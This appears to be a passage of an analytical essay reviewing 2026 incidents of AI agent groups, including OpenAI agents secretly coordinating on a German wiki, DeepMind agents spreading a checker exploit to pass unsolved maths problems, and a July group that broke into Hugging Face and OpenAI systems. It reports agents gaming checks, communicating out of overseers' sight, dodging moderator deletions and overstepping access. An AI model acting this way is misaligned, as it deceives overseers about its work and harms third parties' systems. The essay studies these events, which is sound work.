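### A German wiki and a mathematics contest

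*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case like the July board, in which agents exchanged messages for about two months on a largely dormant programming wiki. Independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to the agents, many of which shared answers to a test or ways around its restrictions. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page. OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after Reuters reported it.

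Google DeepMind observed a similar spread of cheating in an experiment summarised in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, a public board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs, and warned them not to bypass the automatic checker. In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the checker. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the checker on the other 34 problems without solving them.

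Nine agents used the trick readily and five more used it after hesitating, but 24 refused and protested. The remaining 62 never noticed. Among the agents that knew about the cheating, objectors outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14, but they couldn't stop it because no one was reading the channel for complaints and agents couldn't remove a false proof from the library. Cheating was also much faster than doing mathematics, so a small minority could use up the problems before most of the group knew what was happening.

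This was a single run, but it makes the near-unanimity on OpenAI's board look less inevitable. The two groups may have behaved differently because of their models or because of selection, since most of OpenAI's agents had come to the board looking for a way to cheat, while DeepMind's had started with honest work.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Incidents become public because something went wrong, so they can't show whether large groups of agents usually cause trouble. OpenAI provided a different kind of case in September, when its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. They proved that, under the equations that describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

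According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages. The agents could talk only within their own group, and OpenAI kept them isolated and monitored. Its staff gave different groups different versions of the problem and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. OpenAI reports no misbehaviour. The public dispute was over credit, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents it as a question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

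The run shows that thousands of agents can exchange millions of messages without any reported harm. Unlike the July agents, these had a task that turned out to be possible, permission to communicate, close supervision and a newer model, and the run doesn't show which of these differences mattered, if any did. OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki for a long time, so the fact that it reported no misbehaviour is weaker evidence than an outside investigation that found none. OpenAI also didn't publish a comparison with 10,000 agents working separately, so it is unclear how much of the success came from coordination.

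| Case | Owners | Shared goal | Capability | Human prompting | Effects outside the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, early 2026 | Thousands of people | No | Mixed; the best public models could do tasks of about 5 hours | Common, but its extent is disputed | Few confirmed, mostly scams and token promotion |
| German wiki, to June | OpenAI | Passing a test | Not published | None known beyond the test itself | Thousands of edits to someone else's website |
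| OpenAI message board, July | OpenAI | Separate tasks, but a common wish to fool the scorer | Mostly an unreleased model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | People set the tasks but did not direct the board | Break-ins at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI |
| DeepMind mathematics contest | Google DeepMind | Solving 71 problems, with some rivalry | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None during the run | None reported |
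| Navier–Stokes, September | OpenAI | Yes | An unreleased model well above GPT-6 Astra | Repeated guidance from staff | A proof and a dispute over credit |

### Scoring the early inferences

**Stronger agents did pass on unsafe instructions, as predicted.** On 18 February, Kantrowitz (2026) warned in *The First AI Social Network Is a Warning Shot* that small flaws such as poisoned prompts could "cascade across a swarm". Agents on OpenAI's board later passed on methods of attack and orders to use them, and DeepMind's agents passed on a way to cheat. This evidence is better than Moltbook's because investigators could trace particular messages from the agent that wrote them to agents that acted on them. But these agents invented the unsafe instructions themselves, whereas poisoned prompts usually come from an attacker, so the later cases don't test how well strong agents resist an attacker.

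Stronger agents did sometimes correct one another, as the early communities suggested, but their objections were not a reliable safeguard. Manik and Wang had interpreted warnings under risky Moltbook posts as agents enforcing norms without human oversight. Stronger agents can also object, and one veto on OpenAI's board worked. There is some further evidence from the AI Village, where agents work together openly. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* reports that many agents there spent time reasoning about how to game their scores, and that they sometimes corrected themselves and sometimes each other. However, objections failed to stop the cheating at DeepMind or the attack at OpenAI. No one has tested whether agents would police their own group better with a working complaints channel and the power to remove false proofs.

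Stronger agents contradicted the early suggestion that coordination would stay shallow. Li and colleagues found that Moltbook's agents hardly influenced one another, and The Decoder called the site a "massive void". Five months later, hundreds of agents were dividing up work and handing projects to successors, though they sometimes coordinated badly. Some overwrote each other's work, and one gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Li and colleagues' finding may still be right about Moltbook itself.

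**The idea that agents' plots are only talk has been contradicted for cheating and hacking but not tested for grander plans.** Kantrowitz wrote in *MoltBook Is A Warning* (6 February 2026) that Moltbook's agents were "mostly roleplaying this time", which was a fair description of the forum. In July, though, agents made plans and carried them out against real systems. They wanted to pass a test, had no manifesto and showed little interest in ruling anyone, so the dramatic posts on Moltbook were a poor guide to which plots agents would act on. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects groups that escape control to develop more ambitious goals over time, because an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others, but it acknowledges that the July group stayed focused on its test.

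On 3 February, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported another early argument, the economist Tyler Cowen's warning that agents are harmless until people grant them access. The July agents got onto the internet and into another company's systems without anyone granting them access. Limiting permissions is still sensible, but the limits have to withstand agents that try to get round them.

### Was any of this predictable in February?

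On 2 February, Clark (2026) asked in *Import AI 443* how agents might use Moltbook as a shared scratchpad for large-scale coordination, which is close to what happened on OpenAI's board. But Clark asked several questions and gave no date or probability for this one, so it is easy to single out in hindsight as a prediction that fits. A fair score would also count the other questions, which the events described here don't test.

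The next day, Kahn suggested more specifically that future agents might develop their own ways of communicating if they kept learning from their interactions. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the July model. It believes the behaviour began as a side effect of training agents to work together on other tasks. This supports Kahn's point about learning, although most messages on the board were in abbreviated English, not a new language.

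The outcome was not obvious even to specialists. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, knew when the investigation began that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls assuming that a few agents had escaped separately and that reports of notes between them might be garbled. Cotra also didn't expect agents to sacrifice their own results for others.

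That last surprise is now a large part of how people describe the incident. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, calls communication and selflessness its most frightening features. The selflessness was real but seems to have been less widespread than this suggests. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, allowing more than one reason per agent. According to the model, 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help peers or the group. The researchers didn't check the labels in detail, but the gap is wide.

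Moltbook deserves only modest credit for the predictions that came true. Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that groups of agents could acquire dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had, so a reader of their survey could have expected something like the July incident without seeing the forum. The behaviour also appears to have had different causes. Moltbook's agents often posted because a checklist or an operator told them to. OpenAI's agents had learned in training to cooperate and to pursue high scores, and then faced tasks they couldn't complete honestly. Someone forecasting from Moltbook could therefore have predicted the behaviour correctly while misidentifying its cause.

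### Strong agents with many owners

Each of the later groups in the table belonged to a single company, so none of them shows what happens when strong agents with many different owners meet in the open, the setting that Moltbook was supposed to foreshadow. Agents from one company may find it unusually easy to cooperate because they share a model and often a task. Agents working for rival owners would have more to hide from one another and more to gain by cheating. They might be slower to form a group like the one in July, or they might collude at their owners' expense.

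Consumer products such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots have begun to create part of this setting by giving many separate customers capable agents. Two customers' agents could meet without a forum, while arranging an appointment or negotiating a sale. But nobody appears to have published a study of Muse or Dots agents interacting, and Mark Zuckerberg's network of billions of Muses was still an ambition in October.

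The safeguards on consumer products should make an attack like July's much less likely for each agent, although a large enough increase in the number of agents could cancel that out. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This would help only if an agent can distinguish a legitimate request by another customer's agent from an attempt to recruit it.

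Strong agents may already be meeting in places that no company set up for them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported in September that volunteers kept finding new sites, beyond the German wiki, where agents had gathered. Researchers would have to establish whose agents these were and what they had been told to do before using such sites as evidence about agents with different owners.
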